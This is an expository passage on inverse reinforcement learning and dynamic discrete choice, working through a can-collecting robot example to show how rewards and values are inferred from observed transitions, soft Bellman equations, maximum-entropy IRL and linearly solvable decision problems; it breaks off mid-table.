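# Inferring value functions from the transition dynamics of an agent's internal states

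## What is observed and what is to be inferred

A value function assigns a number to each state an agent can be in: the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, an engineer chooses the reward and the program estimates the values. In the inverse problem, an observer does not know the agent's reward and tries to infer it by watching the agent. Russell (1998) posed this problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had spent years estimating preferences from recorded choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete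 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and treat them as approaches to the same problem. The largest real-world application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and uses data from 110 million trips.

Those trips are outward choices. In a harder version of the problem, the observer has only a record of the agent's internal states, such as its beliefs, sensory signals, drives or network activations. The question is whether the observer can tell from the order of these states which ones the agent is steering toward.

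### A robot and its battery

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It runs on a rechargeable battery and distinguishes only two levels of charge, high and low. Suppose an observer has only a log of many thousands of battery readings, one per time step. In this log, the next reading is high half the time after a high reading and nine times in ten after a low one.

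The same log could come from a robot that is steering toward a full battery, as it appears to be, from one that is steering toward cans and charges only as a means to get them, or from one that isn't steering at all because someone in the office plugs it in whenever it slows down. We need some definitions to say what would distinguish these cases.

A state describes the system at one moment in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what comes next. This sufficiency is called the Markov property, and the textbook treats it as a requirement on the description, not on the world. If a robot's next reading also depended on the age of its battery, the state would have to include that age. States can be sensor readings or memories, and some can be "entirely mental", such as being unsure where an object is. The textbook counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment,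 including a robot's sensors and an animal's muscles, even though they are inside the body. Here, an "internal" state is one inside the body or the network, even where the textbook would assign it to the environment.

An action is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge. The transition probability T(x'|x,a) is the chance that state x' comes next when the agent takes action a in state x. A policy π(a|x) gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy and transition probabilities together fix the transition dynamics, which are all that the observer of the battery log can estimate:

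u(x'|x) = Σ π(a|x) T(x'|x,a), summing over actions a.

Suppose the robot always searches when its charge is high, and a search leaves the battery high half the time. When its charge is low, it recharges nine times in ten and otherwise waits. Recharging always brings the battery to high and waiting always leaves it low, so u(high|low) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, as in the log.

A reward is a number that scores a single state or step. Let each can count 1, and let a search bring in 5 cans on average, a wait 2 and a recharge none. The average reward r is then 5 in the high state and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the low state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by that factor for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a can two steps away is worth a quarter of a can now. The value V(x) is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards from x onward, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

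V(x) = r(x) + γ Σ u(x'|x) V(x'), summing over next states x'.

In words, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted average worth of whatever follows it. For the robot the solution is 8 for high and 4 for low:

V(high) = 5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4) = 8
V(low) = 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) = 4

When γ is below 1, no other pair of numbers solves the equation for these rewards. For an agent that always picks the best action, the equation is the same except that a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy.

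However, the observer does not know the rewards, and without them the Bellman equation places no limit on the values. For example, values of 0 for high and 10 for low, which would describe a robot that seeks out a flat battery, satisfy the equation with the same transitions if the rewards are −2.5 for high and 9.5 for low. Any other pair of values would also satisfy it, given suitable rewards. A transition record is therefore evidence about values only if the observer also assumes some connection between what the agent does and what is good for it.

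### Measuring randomness and departure

Most of those assumptions involve one of two quantities from information theory. One is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is and equals −Σ π(a) ln π(a) for probabilities π(a). The robot's choice on low charge, 90% recharge and 10% wait, has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin flip and 0 for a choice made with certainty. Many IRL models add an entropy bonus to the agent's reward, which turns the ordinary Bellman equation into the soft Bellman equation.

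Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, u, departs from another, p. It equals Σ u(x') ln [u(x')/p(x')], which is the average, over outcomes drawn from u, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under u than under p. Suppose that, without control, a low battery would be equally likely to be high or low at the next step. The robot's 90/10 transitions diverge from that by 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Identical distributions give 0. The order matters, since swapping u and p here gives 0.51, and the divergence is infinite if an outcome is possible under u but impossible under p. Linearly solvable decision problems use this number as the penalty for departing from the agent's baseline dynamics, the transitions that would occur without any control.

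### What "the agent's values" can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and arguments about inferred values often slide between them.

"Value function" may mean a reward function that rationalises the behaviour. Ng and Russell characterise the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. An agent that maximised any of them could act just as the observed one does, but the observed agent need not contain a reward function at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes this point against a definition under which a mouse pursues cheese to the extent that the hypothesis of cheese-seeking predicts its moves. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random cannot be distinguished from one that is looking for it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is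 not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right about rationalising rewards, but it may be too strong as a general thesis, since some models still predict the mouse's moves when the cheese is moved and others do not.

"Values" may also mean V, the expected future reward of each state, which can easily differ from the state's immediate reward. In a grid world from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where the agent moves at random, leaving one cell gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge and lose points. Another cell gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that IRL tends to confuse reward and value when researchers apply it to people. If Miriam gets a flu shot because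 she cares about not having flu, an IRL program may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its own reward plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things that matter. If flu counts as −10 and the shot cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, vaccination has a value of 2 to her even if it has no reward of its own. The objection applies to a model whose states record only whether she is vaccinated. If the states also record whether she has flu, an IRL method can place the reward on health, although a reward for the vaccination itself would still fit the same visit to the clinic.

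In the most demanding sense, a value function is a quantity that the agent itself represents and uses. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the brain represents such a quantity. In the usual experiment, as *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) describes it, researchers infer subjective values from a subject's choices between goods and then use them to interpret the activity of neurons. Many neurons track the inferred values, and the same paper cites experiments that used electrical stimulation to link choice causally to the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, acknowledge the correlations but argue that the brain does not represent value at all.

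Language models allow more direct tests. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) compared the activations of the model Qwen3-8B before and after an answer met a hidden criterion in a scripted guessing game. The difference gave them a direction in activation space. On competition mathematics problems, pushing the activations up along this direction made the model backtrack less, and pushing them down made it backtrack more. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, which a correlation alone could not provide. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary result from a cruder intervention, in which switching off the top 1% of "value neurons" in certain layers of a model harmed its mathematical reasoning. Even good evidence of this kind may concern something narrower than a model's preferences. When Jiang and colleagues raised the "value"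 of one option in the user's message, the model did not choose it more often, and they take the direction to reflect the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the option is.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and related methods infer rewards that would rationalise the observed transitions, along with the corresponding value function V. No record of transitions, however long, can establish whether the agent represents either the rewards or V. Testing that requires finding the quantity inside the agent and changing it to see what happens.

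### What the observer can record

IRL normally assumes a log of states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the standard data set as a fixed list of (state, action, next state) triples without rewards. Its examples include workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying a helicopter.

An observer who sees only states can fail to distinguish two robots that act differently and have different values. Another robot in the same office keeps searching on low charge. Nine times in ten the battery runs flat, and someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, which carries a penalty of 3 points. One time in ten it finishes the search with its 5 cans and stays at low. Its battery log has the same statistics as that of the robot that recharges: low leads to high with probability 0.9. Yet its average reward on low charge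 is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 5 = −2.2, and its values are 7 for high and 1 for low, against 8 and 4 for the robot that recharges. A log of actions would distinguish the two, but an observer who also knew what the cans were worth and assumed that the stranded robot was choosing well would wrongly conclude that being rescued carries little or no penalty.

Internal variables can also help when behaviour has more than one explanation. In De Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. His behaviour fits both explanations, and measuring what he believed about the can would decide between them. But a recording of neurons or activations is not already divided into states, and it may not include the agent's actions. An observer with thousands of internal measurements may be no better placed than the one with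 the battery log until someone decides which measurements make up the state.

### What every method needs besides data

However good the record, the observer has to supply four further things before any method returns values:

1. A choice of states. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives the definition from physical systems, the smallest set of variables that suffices to predict or control what happens next, and argues that in cognitive agents goals and state representations depend on each other. An observer who logs only the battery may discover a taste for charge but never one for cans.

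2. A baseline or a set of options. The robot spends about 64% of its time at high charge. That suggests steering if the charge would otherwise drift evenly between the two levels, and suggests nothing if the office staff plug the robot in.

3. A model of how the agent chooses. With the rewards given earlier, recharging and waiting on low charge are worth exactly 4 each, so a perfectly rational robot could divide its choices between them in any proportion. Under a model in which the odds of an action rise exponentially with its value, the observed 9 to 1 means a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 times the temperature, the parameter that sets how random the choices are. Rawat and Rust note that the two traditions explain such randomness differently: economists put it down to things the agent sees and the observer does not, while IRL researchers build a preference for randomness into the agent.

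4. A restriction on possible rewards. A common one, which Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe, makes the reward a weighted sum of features that the observer picks in advance. For the robot these might be cans collected and rescues needed, which would leave only two weights to estimate.

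## From observed choices to rewards: inverse reinforcement learning and the soft Bellman equation

Kalman (1964) asked when a control law, a fixed rule for steering a system, is optimal for some cost, 34 years before Russell named inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the subject back to this question. Kalman wanted to know whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, which penalizes the squares of the error and the effort.

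A system with one variable shows what an answer looks like. Let x be the system's deviation from its target, and suppose that without control it grows at a rate equal to x. A controller pushes back with force kx, and any k above 1 brings x back to zero. Let the cost per second be qx² plus the square of the force. Standard control theory gives the best k for this cost as 1 + √(1 + q), which rearranges to q = k² − 2k. An observer who sees k = 3 can conclude that q = 3. A controller with k = 1.5 also works, but its q would be −0.75, which would reward deviation from the target. So some working controllers are not optimal for any sensible cost. For the rest, the cost is unique, but only because its assumed form has a single unknown, q.

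### Rewards that make a policy optimal

A reward function with a separate number for every state leaves much more to find. Ng and Russell gave the condition that such a reward must meet if the agent always takes the best action and the reward depends only on the state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive it in two steps. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next one, and let P* be the same table under the observed policy. The Bellman equation V = r + γP\*V then has the solution

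V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. A state pays the same reward whichever action the agent takes there, so one action can beat another only by leading to better states. The observed policy is therefore optimal exactly when

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

in every state. In words, no alternative action leads to a higher average value at the next step than the observed one.

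Suppose a version of the can-collecting robot always searches when its charge is high, where it has no other option, and always recharges when its charge is low, where it could have waited. With γ = 0.5, V(high) − V(low) is 0.8 × [r(high) − r(low)], and the inequality requires only that this difference not be negative. Rewards of 5 for high and 0 for low satisfy the inequality, as do rewards of 1,000 and 999.

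Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition. When r is zero everywhere, the left side of the inequality is zero for any policy in any environment. A constant reward satisfies it too, because if all outcomes are equally good, whatever the agent does is optimal.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and they suggest choosing the reward that "maximally differentiates" the observed policy from the alternatives. Their linear program maximizes the sum, over all states, of the gap in next-step value between the observed action and the next-best action. It caps the size of rewards, because otherwise scaling them up could increase this sum without limit. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour solutions in which most states have a reward of zero. A computer can solve this program quickly.

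For the robot, with a cap of 10, the program maximises 0.8 × [r(high) − r(low)] − λ(|r(high)| + |r(low)|). The solution is r(high) = 10 and r(low) = −10 if λ is below 0.8, and zero for both if λ is above 0.8. Only the sign comes from the robot, and the observer's settings determine the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind always exists and recommend setting λ just below it. They say users can choose any positive number for the cap.

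The margin method can do better than this suggests when there are more states and actions. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid with a known reward, where 10% of moves went in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were identical up to scale), and the best policy for the recovered reward matched the original policy in 94% of cells.

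The method can also fail when the states leave out what the agent wants. For example, the robot might also have the option to wait on high charge, which keeps the charge high. If it still always searches, and searching runs the battery down half the time, then low charge must be worth at least as much as high charge for searching to be optimal. Recharging on low requires the reverse, so the two values must be equal, and only constant rewards fit. The robot is searching for cans, but it appears indifferent to everything because the observer's states do not include them. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated snake that chased a reward around a grid. The reward moved each time the snake reached it, so the snake's choices were inconsistent when pooled. They had to divide the record into segments and infer a reward for each.

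### What mistakes reveal

Suppose recharging when its charge is low is worth 4 to the robot and waiting is worth 3. A perfect optimiser recharges every time, and would do the same if waiting were worth 0 or 3.99. The observer therefore learns no more about the size of the gap from a thousand recharges than from one. As Cao and colleagues point out, the choices of a perfect optimiser do not vary smoothly with its rewards, so most changes in the rewards do not change its behaviour.

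Now suppose the robot sometimes picks the worse action, but less often when it would lose more by doing so. Under the rule derived below, with a temperature of 1, it recharges 98% of the time if waiting is worth 0, 73% if waiting is worth 3, and 50.2% if waiting is worth 3.99. An observer who knows this rule can therefore estimate the difference in value between the two actions by counting how often the robot chooses each.

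### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

The most common assumption about that dependence gives the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. Write Q(x,a) for the value of taking action a in state x and carrying on as usual afterwards:

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ T(x'|x,a) V(x'), summing over next states x'.

On top of its reward, the agent earns τ times the entropy of its choice, where τ is the temperature. In each state it sets its probabilities π(a|x) to maximise

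Σ π(a|x) Q(x,a) − τ Σ π(a|x) ln π(a|x), summing over actions a.

Consider what happens if the agent moves a sliver of probability from action b to action a. Per unit moved, the first sum rises by Q(x,a) − Q(x,b), and the entropy bonus falls by τ[ln π(a|x) − ln π(b|x)]. At the maximum, the gain and the loss cancel, so for every pair of actions

Q(x,a) − τ ln π(a|x) = Q(x,b) − τ ln π(b|x).

The quantity Q − τ ln π is therefore the same for all actions in a state. Call it c. The thing the agent maximises is the average of Q − τ ln π over its actions, so its maximum is also c, and the maximum is by definition the value of the state. Hence c = V(x), which gives the identity

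τ ln π(a|x) = Q(x,a) − V(x).

Dividing by τ and taking exponentials gives π(a|x) = exp{[Q(x,a) − V(x)]/τ}. These probabilities must sum to 1, which is possible only if

V(x) = τ ln Σ exp[Q(x,a)/τ].

This is the soft Bellman equation. Its right-hand side, a log-sum-exp, replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation, and the resulting policy is a softmax. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) calls Q − V the soft advantage of an action. It is never positive, because V includes the bonus for keeping the other actions open.

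For the robot's choice between recharging, with Q = 4, and waiting, with Q = 3, a temperature of 1 gives V = ln(e⁴ + e³) ≈ 4.31. The identity then gives ln π = 4 − 4.31 = −0.31 for recharging, a probability of 73%, and 3 − 4.31 = −1.31 for waiting, a probability of 27%. As a check, the average Q under these probabilities is 3.73 and their entropy is 0.58, which add up to 4.31. Other temperatures give different results from the same two Qs:

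| Temperature | Probability of recharging | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.31 |
| 4 | 56.2% | 6.30 |

At a temperature of 4, V is well above either Q, and more than a third of it is the bonus for variety. Kang shows that, at a temperature of 1, V always lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions. At a temperature of τ, the upper limit is the largest Q plus τ times that logarithm, so as τ falls to zero, V approaches the largest Q and the soft equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. Kang also proves that for given rewards, and with γ below 1, the soft equation has exactly one solution. Applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time.

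### Maximum entropy and feature matching

The exponential form also follows from a principle that the physicist Jaynes proposed in 1957. He argued that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the most random distribution that agrees with them, because any other would assume something the data do not support. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this principle to driving in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because driving records are noisy and no single reward makes every recorded trip optimal.

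The averages are of features, such as distance on motorways or the number of left turns. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, any policy with the same expected feature totals as the driver earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, so an imitator can do as well as the driver without learning the weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) accordingly treats matching feature totals as one way to define precisely what it means for two agents to behave alike.

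Many distributions over routes match the totals. In a road network without randomness, the one with maximum entropy gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This model is a special case of the linearly solvable decision problem. Suppose three equally good routes lead home. One starts with a left turn, and the other two start with a right turn and divide later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that applies a softmax at each junction, using ordinary values without the entropy bonus, gives the two turns at the first junction 1/2 each because their values are equal. The left-hand route then gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, only because of where the roads divide. Rawat and Rust describe this fault, known as label bias, in an earlier Bayesian version of IRL. The soft Bellman equation avoids it because the value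 of the right turn includes τ ln 2 for the later choice, which raises the probability of turning right to 2/3.

To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and repeats three steps. It solves the soft Bellman equation backwards from the destination to get a policy, works forwards to find the feature totals that this policy would produce, and then changes each weight in proportion to

observed feature total − predicted feature total.

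Suppose a driver can go home by motorway or by a back road, the routes differ in nothing else, and the driver takes the motorway on 73% of days. With a weight of 0 on "motorway" and a temperature of 1, the model predicts 50%. The observed frequency is higher by 0.23, so the weight goes up. At a weight of 0.5 the prediction is 62%, and at a weight of 1 it matches the observed 73%, so the search stops. This difference between observed and predicted frequencies is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the weights that match the features also make the recorded choices most probable. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used the method to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers with nearly 80% accuracy on trips held back from the fitting.

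Agreement on the features is weaker evidence because the method forces the model to match them. If the driver avoids the back road because of its potholes, and no feature records potholes, the model will still match the motorway total exactly, but its learned reward will reflect a preference for motorways instead.

### When the environment is random too

The 2008 method measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which works when each action has a single outcome. But in a random environment, this entropy includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, so the model can attribute chance outcomes to the agent's choices.

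Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and a fair coin toss that gives 2 or nothing, so both options are worth 1 on average. The 2008 formula weights each trajectory by its probability in the environment times the exponential of its reward. The sure reward has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the toss has a total weight of 0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰ ≈ 4.19. The model predicts that an agent with no taste for risk will choose the toss 61% of the time, and that the coin will then land on the winning side 88% of the time.

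Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent could know when it made them. Their measure, causal entropy, is the expected discounted sum of −ln π(a|x) along the trajectory. Rawat and Rust explain that maximising it subject to the same feature totals gives exactly the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation derived above. The coin toss and the sure reward now have equal Q-values, so the model predicts that the agent will choose each half the time. The correction is important for an observer working from transition records because most records mix the agent's actions with events outside its control.

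### From Q back to reward

The definition of Q also works in reverse. If an observer has Q for every state and action, the soft Bellman equation gives V, and the reward is whatever remains after subtracting the future:

r(x,a) = Q(x,a) − γ Σ T(x'|x,a) V(x').

This calculation is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Reward functions and Q functions correspond one to one, so a program can search over either. Garg and colleagues (2021) used this correspondence in a method called IQ-Learn. Earlier methods alternated between adjusting the reward and solving for the agent's best policy under it. IQ-Learn adjusts only Q, which determines the policy through the softmax, so it needs no separate policy search. It then computes the reward by subtraction.

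The original battery robot, which recharges nine times in ten when its charge is low, illustrates the subtraction. The observer knows that a search brings in 5 cans and a wait brings in 2, but doesn't know the robot's reward for recharging. In this example, γ = 0.5 and the temperature is 1, measured in cans.

The identity gives the Q of waiting as V(low) + ln 0.1, or V(low) − 2.30. The definition of Q gives it as 2 + 0.5 × V(low), since waiting leaves the charge low. Setting these equal gives V(low) = 8.61. Only one action is available on high charge, so there is no entropy bonus, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives V(high) = 9.54. The Q of recharging is V(low) + ln 0.9 = 8.50. Subtracting the discounted future value, 0.5 × 9.54 = 4.77, leaves a reward of 3.73 for recharging.

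In the original example, recharging had a reward of 0, and the 9-to-1 split broke a tie arbitrarily. Under the soft model, unequal frequencies must reflect unequal values, so recharging must be worth more. The inferred reward is 3.73 times the temperature, so it approaches 0 only as the temperature does.

Data on choices cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards, because an agent with doubled rewards and a doubled temperature acts identically (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). Researchers usually set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise.

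The calculation also relied on knowing the rewards for searching and waiting. The choice frequencies alone determine only Q − V in each state, so many different rewards fit them equally well.

### The economists' route to the same equations

Economists had derived these equations two decades before the maximum-entropy papers, using a model in which the agent does not choose at random. Rust (1987) studied how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company decided each month whether to replace an engine. The superintendent sometimes made different decisions for buses with the same mileage, whereas a perfect optimiser who saw only the mileage would have treated such buses alike. Rust assumed that the superintendent also saw factors that the economist did not. These factors gave each option an extra reward ε(a), drawn afresh every period, and the superintendent always chose the option with the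 largest Q(x,a) + ε(a).

The extra rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. This distribution is useful because the maximum of several independent Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution. With a temperature of 1, and ignoring a constant shift that gives the draws a mean of zero, the probability that Q(x,a) + ε(a) is below y is exp(−e^(Q(x,a)−y)). The probability that the maximum is below y is the product of these probabilities, exp(−e^(−y) Σ e^Q(x,a)), which describes a Gumbel distribution centred on ln Σ e^Q(x,a). The average value of the best option is therefore the log-sum-exp, and a similar calculation shows that the probability of each option being best is the softmax.

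Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks have a mean of zero and their scale matches the temperature. The same rewards then give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories in both models, so a researcher could not determine which model is true from any amount of data on states and actions. The entropy bonus corresponds to the average hidden reward in the economists' model. When an agent takes an action it chooses with probability π, its hidden reward for that action averages −τ ln π. At a temperature of 1, the robot that waits 10% of the time does so when something hidden, perhaps a colleague approaching with a can, makes waiting worth an average of 2.3 cans more than usual. When it recharges, the hidden reward averages 0.1. Weighted by how often the robot takes each action, the average is 0.33, which is the entropy of its choice.

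Researchers can therefore interpret the same wait as a lapse, as a liking for variety, or as the right decision given information they lack. Rawat and Rust prefer the last interpretation and say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention Matejka and McKay's (2015) explanation, in which the softmax arises because learning about the options takes effort. This explanation works for a single choice, but extending it to a sequence requires modeling how the agent's beliefs change as it learns. The choice of interpretation doesn't affect predictions in the same setting, but it matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, since removing the "noise" would benefit an agent that errs and harm one that was responding to something real.

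The algorithms run in parallel too. Rust's method tries a set of reward weights, solves the soft Bellman equation for them, checks how probable they make the recorded choices, and tries again. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same two loops. Solving the equation at every trial is slow when there are many states, and Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way around it. Subtracting the identity for one action from the identity for another eliminates V:

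τ ln [π(a|x)/π(b|x)] = Q(x,a) − Q(x,b).

An economist can count how often people choose each action and compute the differences in Q directly from the frequencies. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a few linear calculations at the start then remove the need to solve the Bellman equation repeatedly. The estimates are less precise, because errors in the counts carry over into the weights, and the logarithm magnifies them for rare actions. If an action never appears in the data, the formula would assign it a Q of minus infinity.

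IQ-Learn has a form of this weakness. According to Rawat and Rust, methods of its kind enforce the Bellman equation only on the states and actions that the expert visits, which leaves Q undetermined everywhere else. They also describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method that combines Hotz and Miller's inversion with neural networks and requires the observer to know the reward of one action in each state, such as waiting in the robot example.

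### Agents that are noisy in other ways

All of this depends on the agent's mistakes following the softmax rule, and many agents' mistakes do not. Some simple reinforcement-learning programs take the action they rate best 90% of the time and another at random otherwise, regardless of how bad the other is. For every two-way choice such a program made, an observer using the soft model would infer a value gap of 2.2 times the temperature, whether the true gap was a hundredth of a can or a thousand cans. Other machines follow the rule by design, including programs trained with an entropy bonus. Language models pick each word-piece by a softmax over scores, but those scores may not be values.

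A more serious problem is that people's errors are often systematic. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) object that nearly all IRL research assumes an ideal or nearly ideal agent and attributes all its observed behavior to a single reward function. They model the agent in two stages, one that turns observations into internal states such as beliefs, and one that turns internal states into actions. Either stage can be faulty. A robot that wrongly believed its charger usually failed would rarely use it, and a standard IRL program would infer that it disliked being charged. Their method fits other quantities alongside the reward, such as how biased the agent's beliefs are and how flexibly it departs from its habits. This is more realistic, but each added quantity is another possible explanation for the same choices.

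The softmax also treats identical options as if they were distinct. If the robot gets a second charging socket identical to the first, the predicted odds of charging rather than waiting in a one-off choice double from 9:1 to 18:1. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after a commuter who is predicted to be more likely to take the bus when the company paints half its buses another colour. It happens because the model gives each socket its own independent hidden reward, although two identical sockets should share one. The same property fixed label bias in the example of the three routes. Counting every route separately is sensible if the routes really differ, but a mistake if two of them differ only in the last few metres.

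Defenders of the noise model usually say that it is an assumption like any other and that an observer can test it by prediction. A good fit to the original log does not test it, because the reward r(x,a) = τ ln π(a|x), which makes V zero everywhere, perfectly fits any policy that gives every action some probability. This is the soft model's counterpart to Ng and Russell's zero reward. To test the model, the observer has to restrict the rewards in advance or change the situation. For instance, the softmax rule implies that doubling the stakes in a one-off choice squares the odds, so that 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. For the program that errs at a fixed rate, the odds would stay at 9 to 1, so an experimenter who can alter the stakes could tell the two apart.

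Some models of this family have passed demanding tests. Todd and Wolpin (2006) studied a field experiment in Mexico in which the government paid families to keep their children in school. They estimated their model using only families who received no payment, and Rawat and Rust report that it accurately predicted how the payments changed the other families' behaviour. This is strong evidence for the model as a whole but weaker evidence for each of its parts, because errors in the noise model and the reward can offset each other over the range the experiment covers.

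The same difficulty arises in finding which part of a model is at fault when a prediction fails. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that professional tennis players do not choose the direction of their serves optimally. Rawat and Rust explain that Anderson and colleagues could attribute this to the players' mistaken beliefs about their chances because they took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Few inverse problems allow this assumption, because the reward is usually what the observer is trying to find.

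## Linearly solvable decision problems: reading values from state transitions alone

Most of the methods above need a log of actions, which a record of internal states may not include. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) proposed a class of problems without separate actions, in which the agent chooses the transition probabilities directly and is penalized for changing them. An observer who knows what the transitions would have been without the agent can compute differences in V from how often states follow one another.

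### The model

Each state has a reward r(x), which Todorov writes as a cost, −r(x). The baseline dynamics p(x'|x) give the probability of each next state when the agent does nothing. The agent can replace them with any probabilities u(x'|x), but it cannot move from x to x' if the baseline never does. Without that rule, it could jump straight to its goal. Each step incurs a control cost equal to the KL divergence of u from p.

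Todorov describes this cost as a system of bribes. Before each step, the agent sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the logarithm of the factor by which it has changed that state's probability. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if it made that state less probable. The KL divergence is the average payment.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a small example in which an agent can bias a fair coin before tossing it. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average, while ruling out heads altogether has a control cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The best plan is to reduce the probability of heads to 27%, for a total cost of 0.38. The agent knows exactly what it wants and makes no mistakes, but its behaviour stays partly random because, in this model, making heads even less likely would add more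 control cost than it saved.

### Why the equation becomes linear

The value of a state is its reward plus the best that the agent can do from there, net of control costs:

V(x) = r(x) + max Σ u(x'|x) { V(x') − ln [u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] },

where the maximum is over the choice of u and the sum is over next states x'. Define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp V(x). Then V(x') = ln z(x'), and the expression in braces becomes

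−ln { u(x'|x) / [p(x'|x) z(x')] }.

Averaged over u, this looks like a negative KL divergence of u from the products p(x'|x) z(x'). However, a KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, and these products do not sum to 1. Their sum is

G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'),

the expected desirability of the next state under the baseline. Dividing the products by G(x) turns them into probabilities, and adding ln G(x) compensates for the division. The quantity to maximise is therefore

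ln G(x) − KL(u ‖ pz/G).

Only the second term depends on u. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best transitions are therefore

u(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G(x),

and the maximum is ln G(x). This leaves V(x) = r(x) + ln G(x), and taking exponentials of both sides gives

z(x) = exp[r(x)] Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

The equation no longer contains a maximum over actions. Each desirability is a weighted sum of other desirabilities, with weights that do not depend on z, so a computer can find all of them by solving one set of linear equations. The starting values come from the terminal states, where the task ends and z is the exponential of the final reward.

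Suppose the can-collecting robot is in a corridor and can be far from its charger, near it, or at it. Without control it drifts. From near, it is equally likely to bump into the charger or to drift to far. From far, it is equally likely to stay or to drift to near. Every step before it reaches the charger has a reward of −1, and the charger itself has a reward of 0 and ends the task. The two linear equations are z(near) = e⁻¹[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × z(far)] and z(far) = e⁻¹[0.5 × z(near) + 0.5 × z(far)]. Their solution gives these values:

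| State | z | V | Baseline | Best transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
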